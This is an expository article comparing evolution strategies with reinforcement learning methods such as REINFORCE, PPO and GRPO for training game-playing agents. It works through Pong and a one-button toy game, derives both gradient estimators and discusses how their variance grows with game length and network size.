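# Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning as rival methods for training game-playing agents

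## Two ways to train an agent that plays games

A computer program can learn a game by trial and error. It plays and receives a score, which a training method uses to make the next attempt slightly better. If the player is a neural network, the method changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Two families of methods for finding these changes have developed side by side for decades. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the individual moves of each game and the rewards that followed them to calculate which way to change each weight. Evolution strategies (ES) use only the final score. They try random changes to all the weights at once and shift the weights towards the changes that scored well.

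Five researchers at the company OpenAI reported in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) that ES, by then about fifty years old, could compete with leading RL methods on standard test games and simulated robots. The claim in the title is bold, and it is not obvious what would count as evidence for or against it, so some terms need defining first.

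### Pong as a running example

In the Atari version of Pong, two paddles bat a ball across the screen, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The first to 21 points wins. The console's built-in program moves one paddle and the learning agent moves the other. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen and responds by moving its paddle up, moving it down or keeping it still.

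An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to its next action. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in pixels and outputs a probability for each move. According to OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, a typical policy has about a million weights. In Pong, an episode is one complete match. The agent's reward is +1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 on all other frames, which are the vast majority. The return is the total reward over the match, so it lies between −21 and +21. A network with random weights usually scores close to −21.

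The state is the full situation of the game at one instant, including the positions of the paddles and the ball and the ball's speed and direction. A single frame does not show direction, so designers usually feed the network several frames in a row. A value function is a learned prediction of future reward from a given state. If the ball is flying towards a corner that the paddle cannot reach, the value of that state is already low, although the agent has not yet lost the point. Value functions are useful for judging single actions because the value falls before the point is lost.

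RL methods also commonly discount later rewards, multiplying each reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a point that arrives 20 steps after an action counts for about 82 per cent of its value, and one that arrives 200 steps later for about 13 per cent. This does little harm in Pong, because a stroke has its effect within a second or two. But in a game where an early decision affects the reward only at the end, discounting removes much of the credit that decision should get.

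This apparatus is needed because it is hard to tell which moves earned a reward. A match has thousands of frames but only a few dozen nonzero rewards. The stroke that wins a point comes many frames before the reward, and what the paddle does in between makes no difference.

### What four methods do with one lucky point

Suppose that early in training the agent loses 21–1, scoring its only point when an accidental stroke got past the opponent. The return is −20 instead of −21. The main methods treat this small improvement quite differently.

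Q-learning keeps an estimate, for every state and action, of the future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The lucky point raises the estimate for the action just before it, and repeated updates carry the increase back to the stroke that caused it. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks a random one. Pong has far too many possible screens for a table of estimates, so the deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to compute the estimates.

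Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy picks each action at random according to its probabilities, so it may act differently in similar situations. The method then raises the probability of actions that were followed by high return and lowers the probability of the rest. To do this, backpropagation works backwards through the network from output to input, calculating how to change each of the million weights. The method also reinforces irrelevant paddle movements after a lucky stroke as much as the stroke itself, and these errors average out only over many matches. ES is usually compared with three policy gradient methods. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) plays many copies of the game in parallel and judges actions with a value function, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) limits how far one update may move the policy, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation)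 limits updates in a similar way with simpler arithmetic.

ES starts from one set of weights and makes, for example, a hundred copies, each with a little random noise added to every weight. Each copy plays a match, which yields a single number, the score. OpenAI describes this as a million numbers (the weights) going in and one number coming out. The method then moves the original weights towards an average of the hundred noise patterns in which better scores count for more. If 99 copies lose 21–0 and one loses 21–1, the weights move towards the noise in that one copy. The calculation uses no information about individual strokes, including which one won the point.

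A genetic algorithm (GA) also scores whole sets of weights, but it keeps the good ones as separate individuals. The copy that lost 21–1 survives, and the next generation consists of mutated copies of it and the other top scorers. Many GAs also combine the weights of two parents. A GA can carry several different players forward at once, whereas ES combines everything it has learned into a single player. Neuroevolution is the common name for training networks by any such method. The score is called fitness, and in games it is usually the return.

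### Where the methods came from

Evolution strategies began in engineering, before they were used to train neural networks. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them in the 1960s as students at the Technical University of Berlin. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, date the decisive experiment to June 1964, when the Berlin group adjusted a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. At each step, the group changed all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts, and kept the new setting unless it was worse. This method did better than both changing one variable at a time and following a gradient.

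Schwefel later had each generation produce many offspring before selection. According to the account he wrote with Beyer, colleagues thought this ridiculous because it delayed the use of information that was already available. He argued, in part, that a parallel computer could test all the offspring at once, though hardly any expert in the 1970s expected to be able to buy one before the end of the century. Four decades later, Salimans and colleagues made essentially the same argument and had the machines to support it. John Holland had developed genetic algorithms in Ann Arbor, Michigan, during the same period as Schwefel's work.

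The older strategies worked well but rested on rules of thumb. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) supplied a mathematical derivation in *Natural Evolution Strategies*. Their method maintains a probability distribution over candidate solutions, estimates how shifting it would change the average fitness, and shifts it in the direction of improvement. The 2017 version of ES is a simplified member of this family. The best-known evolution strategy, CMA-ES, learns how changes in each pair of variables should be related, which for a million weights would require a table of a trillion entries. Salimans and colleagues kept no such table and gave every weight noise of the same size. Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook on neuroevolution, recommend CMA-ES for fewer than a thousand parameters and consider it workable up to about ten thousand.

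Evolved networks had been playing games for years by then. *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014) lists Blondie24, a checkers program that reached human master level; a chess program that learned to play above master level by playing only against itself; and work on Othello, car racing and Atari games. In the board games, the network usually scored positions for a search program that looked several moves ahead, rather than choosing moves itself, so evolution was in effect producing a value function. Standard evolved networks could play Go on a 5×5 board but failed to scale to larger ones, and Risi and Togelius judged neuroevolution uncompetitive at Go.

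RL had its own early success at board games. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which trained its value function by self-play (games against itself), competed with the best human players. RL became the default after two later results. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published a deep Q-network that learned dozens of Atari games from pixels, and in 2016 their program AlphaGo, which combined RL with search and training on human games, beat one of the world's best Go players. Anyone proposing an alternative to RL in 2017 was addressing researchers who had just seen both results.

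### What the rivalry claim asserts

"Reinforcement learning" can mean either a problem or a family of methods. The problem is to act so as to collect as much reward as possible, and evolution strategies are one way to approach it. They compete with the reinforcement learning methods, which learn from individual actions and rewards.

Evolution strategies and policy gradient methods both climb an estimated gradient, so "evolution against gradients" is also a loose description. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the expected return fastest, and ES estimates it by averaging random changes, weighted by their scores. OpenAI calls ES "guess and check" on parameters and policy gradients "guess and check" on actions. Risi, Tang and colleagues point out that Ronald Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, already proposed using it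 as an evolution strategy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) classifies ES as gradient-free in the sense that it needs no derivatives of the function it optimises, but attributes the data inefficiency of natural evolution strategies to "gradient approximation". A GA uses no gradients, and Q-learning uses them to improve its predictions rather than to climb the return directly. ES and policy gradients are therefore closer to each other than either is to the other methods in its own camp. They differ in how much they take from an episode, since ES uses only the total reward and policy gradients use every action and reward along the way.

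That leaves the question of what "alternative" means, and there are three answers which people easily run together.

The 2017 title naturally reads as a claim that **ES can replace RL at equal quality**. Testing that claim requires specifying a budget, because a method may take few hours but many frames of play or a lot of computation. Salimans and colleagues accept that ES generally needs more data and argue that more parallel machines make up for it, so their case depends heavily on measuring elapsed time. They also limit the claim to problems where the gradient has to be estimated by sampling. ES is a poor substitute when the right answers are available and backpropagation can compute the gradient exactly. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on recognising handwritten digits, it was as much as 1,000 times slower.

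**ES is better for some kinds of game.** Salimans and colleagues say these are games with very many time steps, in which actions have long-lasting effects and no good value function is available. Pong hardly fits that description. RL is better for some other games. In the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to fetch a key, and OpenAI found that random actions occasionally reach it while a random network is very unlikely to. Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, add that RL often learns from less data when rewards arrive at every step. An average over fifty games is weak evidence about whether ES is better for some kinds of game, because averaging hides the differences between them.

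**Evolution and reinforcement learning do different jobs and should be combined.** On this view, which method is better matters less. Risi, Tang and colleagues describe a 2018 system by Khadka and Tumer in which an evolving population plays the game and stores its experience. An RL learner trains on that experience, and the system periodically copies the learner's weights into the population. The proper test is to compare the combination with each method alone on the same budget.

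Even if the claim that ES can replace RL is false, the other two claims could still be true. ES could do worse than RL on most games and still be the right choice for a few, or be worth running for what it contributes to an RL learner.

### When the other players learn too

So far the opponent in Pong has been a fixed program, so a set of weights has a definite expected return, and both methods are used to raise it. If the opponent is also learning, the expected return depends on the opponent's current weights too. Weights that win 21–6 today may lose next week without having changed.

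Changing opponents affect the two methods differently. ES compares noisy copies by their scores, and if the copies meet different opponents, one may score well only because its opponent was weak. In RL, a value function that was accurate against an earlier opponent misjudges states against a later one. There may also be no best player. Policy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a learner that always trains to beat its latest opponent can cycle through the three indefinitely. This problem can arise in self-play, in which the agent plays current or past copies of itself, and in coevolution, in which each individual's fitness depends on the other individuals it meets.

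How bad this is depends on what the players want. In a zero-sum game, such as ordinary Pong, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, as in a version of Pong where both paddles earn a point for every stroke that keeps the rally going. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two shops both profit when prices are high, yet each can gain by undercutting the other.

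The standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. This is a sensible target in two-player zero-sum games, because an equilibrium policy guarantees a player the best return it can secure against the strongest opponent. In mixed-motive games, an equilibrium can be a bad outcome. If two competing shops undercut each other, neither may gain by raising its price alone, and both earn less than if they had kept prices high.

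## How each method turns a game's score into a change of weights

Training would be simple if a program could calculate how the return changes when each weight changes. Backpropagation can calculate how a network's outputs change, but the return also depends on the game's rules, which rarely come as formulas that a program could differentiate. The return also tends to change in jumps. If a network playing Pong computes a number for each possible move and always plays the move with the highest number, a tiny change to one weight usually leaves every move, and therefore the score, the same. A slightly larger change alters one move, and the score may jump by a point.

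The smallest game with this problem has one button and one decision. Pressing the button scores 1 and not pressing it scores 0. The policy has a single weight, θ, and presses the button if θ is greater than 0. The return is therefore 0 when θ is at most 0, and 1 when θ is greater. Its slope is zero everywhere except at θ = 0, where it is undefined, so gradient ascent starting there has no gradient to follow.

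Policy gradient methods get around this by adding noise to the actions, and ES does so by adding noise to the weights. Salimans and colleagues explain that either kind of noise makes the average return smooth, so it has a gradient to follow.

### Noise in the actions

Suppose the policy presses the button with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at θ = 0. The expected return is now p, which has a nonzero slope at every θ. At θ = 0 the slope is p(1 − p) = 0.25.

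In a real game nobody has a formula for the expected return, so the method has to estimate the slope from play. Let τ stand for everything that happens in one episode, R(τ) for its return, and P(τ) for the probability that the current weights produce it. The expected return J(θ) is the sum of P(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. A change of weights alters only the probabilities, so

∇J(θ) = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ)

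where ∇ means the list of slopes, one for each weight. Nobody could list every possible episode of Pong. But the chain rule gives ∇P = P ∇log P, and this identity turns the sum into an average, written E, over episodes that the policy actually plays:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ]

The rules of the game now drop out, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows line by line. The probability of an episode is a product of the probability of the starting state, of each action given the state, and of each next state given the action. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the action terms depend on the weights. That leaves

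∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. Backpropagation can compute each term exactly, because it involves only the network. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these REINFORCE updates follow the gradient of the expected return on average.

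For a sigmoid policy like the one in the button game, Williams's formula for ∇log π is y − p, where y is 1 if the policy presses and 0 if it does not. At θ = 0, a press gives the sample 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and no press gives 0 × (0 − 0.5) = 0. Each happens half the time, so the samples average to the correct slope, 0.25, although neither equals it. Williams also allowed the program to subtract a baseline from the return, provided it does not depend on the action just taken. With a baseline of 0.5, both samples become exactly 0.25.

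### Noise in the weights

ES can leave the policy deterministic and change the weights before the episode starts. A copy plays with the weights θ + σε. Here ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise scale σ sets how large the changes are. If F(w) is the return with weights w, ES tries to increase

B(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ]

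which is the average return of the noisy copies around θ.

The derivation uses the same identity as before, with the copy's weights w in place of the episode. Their probability density is a bell curve centred on θ, and its logarithm is −‖w − θ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where ‖w − θ‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. The gradient of this with respect to θ is (w − θ)/σ². Since w − θ = σε, that equals ε/σ, and so

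∇B(θ) = (1/σ) E[ F(θ + σε) ε ]

This update doesn't require backpropagation, because the program generated ε itself and only has to multiply it by a score. In their blog post, Salimans and colleagues describe the method as REINFORCE for an agent whose only action is to choose an entire set of weights.

In the button game, B(θ) is the probability that θ + σε is greater than 0. The noise smooths the step into an S-shaped curve. The curve's slope at θ = 0 is 0.399/σ, where 0.399 is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre. With σ = 0.5, the slope is about 0.798.

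ES can estimate this slope without the formula. For example, the noise values ε = 0.8 and ε = −0.8 produce copies with weights 0.4 and −0.4. The first copy presses and earns 1, so it contributes 1 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The second earns 0 and contributes 0, so the pair's estimate of the slope is the average, 0.8. With σ = 0.5, any pair of opposite noise values gives an estimate equal to the size of ε. The average size of a standard normal number is 0.798, so the estimates average 0.798 over many pairs.

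The figures 0.798 and 0.25 are slopes of two different smooth curves drawn through the same step, so they do not show that ES has the stronger signal. With σ at about 1.6, the ES slope would also be 0.25. Williams pointed out that a unit which adds random noise to its input and compares the sum with a threshold is equivalent to one that chooses its output at random with a suitable probability. Noise in the weight can therefore have exactly the same effect as noise in the action in a game with one decision. The methods differ in longer games because a policy gradient method draws fresh noise for every action, while ES draws it once and keeps it for the whole episode.

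Blurring works far beyond this example. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), a paper on running ES with very large populations, notes that the blurred objective has a gradient even where the score itself jumps. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the slope of the blurred objective changes by at most 2/σ² per unit of distance, even if the score only records right or wrong. Halving σ therefore allows the slope to change up to four times as fast.

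But the noise blurs the score only over the range of θ that it covers. If the button policy starts at θ = −1 with σ = 0.5, a copy presses only when ε is greater than 2, which happens for about 2.3 per cent of copies. With σ = 0.1, ε would have to be greater than 10, which in practice never happens. Every copy then scores 0, so ES has no information about which way to move θ. The sigmoid policy at θ = −1 still presses about 27 per cent of the time.

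### The ES algorithm, line by line

The algorithm in Salimans and colleagues' paper needs a learning rate α, a noise scale σ and some starting weights. Each update, numbered t, has three steps:

1. Draw n lists of noise, ε₁ to εₙ.
2. Play an episode with each set of weights θₜ + σεᵢ and record its return Fᵢ.
3. Set θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α × (1/(nσ)) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ.

The third step uses the formula for ∇B(θ), but replaces the exact expectation with an average over n copies. The learning rate controls how far the weights move. The program then discards the copies and starts again from the new weights.

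Used as it stands, this behaves awkwardly in Pong, where nearly every early return is close to −21. Each copy pushes the weights away from its own noise with a force of about 21, and the useful difference between −21 and −20 is what remains after these pushes have mostly cancelled. Salimans and colleagues therefore used mirrored pairs, testing every ε together with −ε. A pair contributes

( F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε) ) × ε/(2σ)

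If both copies lose 21–0, the pair contributes zero. If the first loses 21–1 and the second 21–0, the weights move towards ε. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) gives the estimator with this factor of ½. Allen, Raisbeck and Lee point out in *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that Salimans and colleagues left it out. Without it, the pair in the button game gives 1.6 instead of 0.8. The direction is the same, and halving the learning rate cancels the difference.

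Salimans and colleagues also replaced the returns with their ranks. Suppose four copies score −21, −20, −19 and +15. The average is −11.25, so the last copy is 26.25 above it and the other three are between 7.75 and 9.75 below it. An update weighted by these differences would consist mostly of the last copy's noise and would treat the −19 copy as almost as bad as the −21 copy. Using evenly spaced ranks of −0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5 still favours the best copy but gives the −19 copy a positive weight. Salimans and colleagues found that ranking reduced the influence of outliers and made ES less likely to get stuck early in training in a local optimum (a point better than its surroundings but not the best overall). *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that extreme scores can make the search converge too early or become numerically unstable. Its experiments used a rank-based scheme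 that gave the worse half of the population no weight.

Ranking also makes the units of the score irrelevant. As Wierstra and colleagues explain, any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the update unchanged. But the update no longer estimates the gradient of the average return. For example, a change of weights that gains one point in nine matches out of ten and loses fifteen in the tenth lowers the average return. Yet in those nine matches, a copy with the change ranks above an otherwise identical copy without it.

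The short program in OpenAI's blog post instead subtracts the scores' mean and divides by their standard deviation. This also does more than change the units, because the standard deviation varies randomly from one batch of copies to the next. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes the resulting change in the estimator as qualitative. If 99 copies lose 21–0 and one loses 21–1, the standard deviation is only about 0.1. The lucky copy's score is then almost ten standard deviations above the mean, and it would be however small its lead was in points.

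Weight decay, the last addition, shrinks all the weights slightly at each update to stop them growing very large compared with the noise. Noise of 0.02 changes a weight of 0.1 by 20 per cent, but a weight of 10 by only 0.2 per cent. If most weights became that large, the copies would play nearly alike, and their scores would give little information about which changes help.

Salimans and colleagues kept σ constant, whereas Wierstra and colleagues had earlier adapted it during training. The earlier work replaced the plain gradient with the "natural" gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution of copies. It did so because plain updates grow as σ shrinks, so a search that reduces its noise to home in on an optimum tends to overshoot it. With a constant σ that is the same for every weight, the natural gradient with respect to θ is σ² times the plain one, and the learning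 rate can include that factor.

### What each method takes from an episode

The policy gradient formula above multiplies every action's term by the return of the whole episode, including rewards that arrived before the action. Those earlier rewards can be left out, and Siboni (2026) explains why in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*. The probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so ∇log π averages to zero over the actions the policy might choose. In the button game at θ = 0, for example, y − p is +0.5 or −0.5 equally often. A reward that has already arrived multiplies both values equally, so on average it adds nothing. Policy gradient methods can therefore multiply each action's term by the sum of the rewards from that action onwards, called the reward-to-go, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

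If the three actions in an episode are followed in turn by rewards of −1, 0 and +1, the return is 0, so the version of REINFORCE that uses the whole return changes nothing. The rewards-to-go are 0, 1 and 1, so the version that uses them makes the second and third actions more likely. If the rewards come in the opposite order, the return is still 0, but the rewards-to-go are 0, −1 and −1, so the same two actions become less likely. ES treats the two episodes identically because it multiplies the noise by 0 in both.

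ES loses this information, but it also needs neither discounting nor a value function, because delaying a reward by a hundred frames makes no difference to ES if the total stays the same. Whether this advantage outweighs the loss depends on how noisy each method's estimate becomes as games get longer and networks get larger.

A policy gradient method needs random actions whose probabilities it can differentiate and a record of the states and actions in each episode, while ES needs only a policy that can play the game. Salimans and colleagues say ES could train networks with binary weights and networks that contain a pathfinding program.

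### ES and finite differences

The method of finite differences is an older way to estimate a slope from scores alone. It estimates the slope for one weight by changing that weight by a small amount h, measuring how much the score changes, and dividing by h. Done one weight at a time, this takes at least a million and one matches for a network with a million weights, even if the scores contain no randomness.

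ES looks like the same method applied in random directions. The noise averages to zero, so subtracting the constant F(θ) from every score does not affect the expected update:

∇B(θ) = E[ ( F(θ + σε) − F(θ) ) × ε/σ ]

Each term is the change in score from changing all the weights at once. Salimans and colleagues note that if each copy changed only one weight, ES would become a pure finite-difference method.

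The arithmetic is nearly the same, but the two methods estimate different things. Finite differences estimate the slope of F at θ, with a slight error for any fixed step size. ES estimates the slope of the blurred function B and, as Allen and colleagues stress, is correct on average. For a smooth return, the two slopes differ by an amount proportional to σ², according to *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025). A smaller σ therefore brings ES closer to the ordinary gradient but makes the estimate noisier. If F(θ) = θ³, for example, the true slope at θ = 1 is 3 and the blurred slope is 3 + 3σ², which is 3.03 for σ = 0.1 and 3.75 for σ = 0.5.

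With larger noise, ES and finite differences can end up in different places. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, compared them on artificial landscapes with two weights. One was a doughnut-shaped ring of high scores around a hole where the score was zero. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole, since most of its noisy copies landed on the ring. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as finite differences did. On a slope interrupted by a flat gap of zero reward, ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the gap and finite differences stopped at it. But on a ridge that narrowed as it rose, finite differences climbed all the way, while ES with σ = 0.12 got stuck where too many of its copies would have fallen off the sides.

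In *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2019), Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues replied that these differences fade in large networks. In one dimension the two estimators can disagree greatly. In the button game with σ = 0.5, the pair ε = ±0.1 gives an ES estimate of 0.1 and a finite-difference estimate of 10, because finite differences divide by the length of the step and ES does not. But with many weights, almost every random ε has nearly the same length, about √d for d weights. Dividing by a near-constant only rescales the result, so the two estimates point the same way. Raisbeck and colleagues concluded that ES might have succeeded in 2017 because it followed the ordinary gradient, rather than because of any benefit from optimising a whole cloud of weights.

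The proof establishes less than that, because it compares ES with finite differences that take the same large random steps, whereas Lehman and colleagues compared ES with tiny changes to one weight at a time. Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the shared estimate matches the ordinary gradient only if σ is small, a condition that is hard to satisfy in a large network. Lehman and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with about 167,000 weights and σ = 0.02. Each weight changes only slightly, but the total distance between the copy and the original is about 0.02 × √167,000, or 8.2.

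Sarkar and colleagues showed that, as networks grow, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks at the same rate as 1/√d, the landscape's curvature can still affect the update however large the network, and if it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit on some smooth functions. For the walking robot, 1/√d is about 0.0024, roughly an eighth of the σ that Lehman and colleagues used. The theorem describes a limit and sets no exact threshold for a single network, but it gives no reason to assume that ES was following the ordinary gradient there. Lehman and colleagues tested this directly by checking how well the trained policies withstood random changes to their weights.

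## When long games and large networks make each estimate noisy

Policy gradients and ES both give gradient estimates that are correct on average, each for its own smoothed version of the return. But each estimate comes from a limited number of episodes and can be far off. The usual measure of this noise is the variance, the average squared distance between an estimate and its mean. Averaging n independent episodes divides the variance by n, so a method whose estimates have ten times the variance needs ten times as many episodes to be equally accurate.

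### Why longer games make policy gradients noisier

Salimans and colleagues argue that the variance of policy gradients grows with T, the number of actions in an episode, while the variance of ES does not. In both methods, the estimate from one episode is a product. One factor is the return minus a baseline. The other is a noise term that records the random choices behind the episode: Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) for policy gradients and ε/σ for ES. If the return depends only weakly on these choices, the variance of the product is roughly the product of the variances:

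Var[policy gradient] ≈ Var[R] × Var[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Var[ES] ≈ Var[R] × Var[ ε/σ ]

The sum in the first line has one term per action. The policy draws fresh noise for every action, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. The sum over an episode of T actions therefore has about T times the variance of a single term. ES draws ε once per episode, so the variance of ε/σ is the same whether the episode lasts 100 actions or 100,000.

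The argument assumes plain Monte Carlo estimates, which multiply the whole return by the whole noise term, without discounting or a value function. It also assumes that single actions correlate only weakly with the return, which Salimans and colleagues believe is true of any hard problem, and that both methods explore to a similar extent, so that Var[R] is about the same in both lines.

Suppose an episode of the one-weight button game now consists of T decisions, and the policy presses with probability 0.5 each time. Each press adds 0.5 to the reinforcement learning noise term and each decision not to press subtracts 0.5, so the variance is 0.25 per decision and T/4 per episode. The ES noise term has variance 1/σ², which is 100 for σ = 0.1. The two variances are equal at T = 400.

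That break-even point holds only if both methods have equally strong signals. Suppose the return is the fraction of decisions on which the agent presses, plus a large amount of luck unrelated to its play. If the ES copies also press at random, with the same sigmoid probabilities, both methods are estimating a slope of about 0.25, and the break-even length is 400 decisions. But if each copy follows the deterministic rule from the original game, it presses either always or never. The slope for ES is then 0.399/0.1, or about 4, and ES is ahead in any episode of two or more decisions.

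Without the luck, ES has no real advantage at any game length. Random presses average out over a long episode, so the variance of the return shrinks to 1/(4T), which cancels the growth of the noise term. The variance of the policy gradient estimate never exceeds 1/8, however long the game, and the variance for ES copies that press at random falls towards about the same level.

Measurements on two simulated control tasks look more like the game with luck. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured the noise scale of policy gradients, which is the variance divided by the squared length of the average estimate and so takes the signal into account. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that has no value function and judges each episode against others from the same starting point. When they made episodes 40 times as long, going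 from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose 41-fold in Pendulum, where the agent swings up a rod (from 13 to 533), and 28-fold in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot (from 144 to 4,032). This is close to the linear growth that Salimans and colleagues predicted.

Wei and colleagues also give a formula for how this noise affects the direction of an update. For an unbiased method with noise scale ν and a batch of B episodes, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients averages about 1/√(1 + ν/B). A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. With ν = 4,032 and 64 episodes, the average is about 0.125.

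### How reinforcement learning assigns credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned a reward. Suppose a good stroke early in an even Pong match raises the agent's chance of winning the rally from 50 to 80 per cent, which improves its expected score margin by 0.6 points. If a method credits the stroke with every later reward, and 30 more points follow, each as random as a coin toss, those points add noise with a standard deviation of about 5.5 to the signal of 0.6.

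Discounting removes most of this noise by giving later points less weight. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) gives an upper bound on the variance of a policy gradient method that credits each reward only to earlier actions. The bound is proportional to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor and T is the number of actions. With γ = 0.99, it reaches 63 per cent of its limit at 100 actions and 99 per cent at 500, so lengthening the game further barely raises it. But discounting also biases the agent against actions whose rewards come late, which is a serious problem if, for example, the agent is trying to influence how an opponent learns over many matches.

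A value function can remove the noise without ignoring the future. The method credits an action with its immediate reward plus the resulting change in predicted value. If the prediction is right, the predicted value rises by 0.6 as the ball leaves the paddle, and the stroke gets that credit whatever happens in the next 30 points. If the value function wrongly predicts a rise of 0.2, the stroke gets 0.2, and averaging over more episodes does not correct the error. PPO has a setting that controls how much it relies on these predictions versus the rewards that actually follow.

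The length of the game still matters when training uses a value function. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) gives an informal proof that a longer horizon adds variance both to the targets used to train the value function and to the estimates of how good each action was.

Wei and colleagues measured the trade-off between noise and bias by comparing PPO with GRPO. In HalfCheetah, PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, but its average estimate always pointed further from the true gradient than GRPO's. Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so GRPO tends to catch up as batches grow. In Pendulum, when episodes lasted 5 actions, GRPO beat the version of PPO that relied most on its value function at every batch size from 4 episodes upwards. To beat it when episodes lasted 25 actions, GRPO needed batches of 256 episodes, and when they lasted 200 actions,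 it needed batches of 65,536.

ES is in much the same position as GRPO here because neither uses a value function. The variance of ES's gradient estimate doesn't grow with the length of the game, T, which gives it an advantage over plain policy gradients. Its advantage over PPO depends on how well PPO's value function predicts returns.

The variance also depends on how random the policy is. *Variance Reduction for Evolution Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (2019) reports that policy gradients have lower variance than ES when the policy is stochastic, but higher variance when it is nearly deterministic. In a game with continuous controls, a policy might add normal noise with standard deviation s to each action. Each action's noise term in the policy gradient then has variance proportional to 1/s², so halving s quadruples this variance.

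### Tests with longer games

Atari agents usually repeat each action they choose for several frames, and the number of frames is called the frame-skip. A Pong agent with a frame-skip of 1 makes about four times as many decisions in the same playing time as one with a frame-skip of 4. Salimans and colleagues trained ES on Pong with frame-skips of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The learning curves looked alike, and each run converged after about 100 updates.

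This is what the variance argument predicts for ES. The experiment is weak evidence for an advantage over RL, because Salimans and colleagues reported no policy gradient runs at the same settings. A fair comparison would also have to adjust the RL agent's discount factor. A factor of 0.99 per decision at a frame-skip of 4 corresponds to about 0.9975 at a frame-skip of 1, so an agent that kept 0.99 would look only a quarter as far ahead in the game.

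Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the methods at different game lengths in *Agentic ESOpt*. They trained a language model with four billion parameters to complete Sudoku boards, filling at most one cell per turn, with a reward only at the end. The table gives the percentage of test boards solved.

| Blank cells | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 56.3 | 67.7 | 62.5 |
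| 15 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 53.1 |

ES moves from second place to first as the game gets longer, but this result is uncertain for three reasons. Each length had only 32 test boards, so a lead of 12.5 points amounts to four boards. Boards with more blanks may also be harder for reasons other than length. Finally, this version of ES gradually reduced σ during training. With a constant σ, ES solved 42.7 per cent of the longest boards, about the same as GRPO. PPO's score of zero is worse than the untrained model's 10.4 per cent, and Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a value function that failed to learn from final rewards alone. That supports the narrower claim that ES is attractive when a good value function is hard to get.

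### What a million weights cost

Large networks can be a problem for ES because it tries random directions in the space of weights, which has one dimension per weight. Salimans and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps needed grows linearly with the number of weights. A network with a million weights could then take a thousand times as many steps as one with a thousand.

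Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, compared how network size and game length affect the number of samples needed. Their upper bound on the samples needed to get close to a point where the gradient is zero is proportional to d² for noise in the weights and to p²H⁴ for noise in the actions, where d is the number of weights, p is the number of values that make up an action, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and H is the length of the episode. Ignoring constants and the required accuracy, the two bounds are equal when d = pH². With a million weights and p = 1, they are equal at H = 1,000.

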